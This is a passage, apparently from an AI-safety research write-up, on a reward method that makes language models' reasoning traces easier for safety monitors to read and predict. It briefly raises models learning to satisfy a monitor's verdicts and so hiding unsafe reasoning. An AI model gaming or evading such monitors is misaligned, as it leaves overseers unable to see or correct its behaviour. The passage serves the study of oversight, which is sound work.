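The method also helped models that had not been deliberately damaged. Monitors predicted their unsafe behaviour better, and more of their reasoning affected the final answer. This counts against a complete ban on training reasoning traces, because the method's reward acts on the text of the trace. But the reward never penalises a warning sign, and it doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, which the model could learn to satisfy.

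This reward can improve monitorability in two ways. The model may reveal a strategy it was already using, or it may switch to one that its trace describes more clearly. The reward doesn't favour either, so a developer still has to check the behaviour separately.
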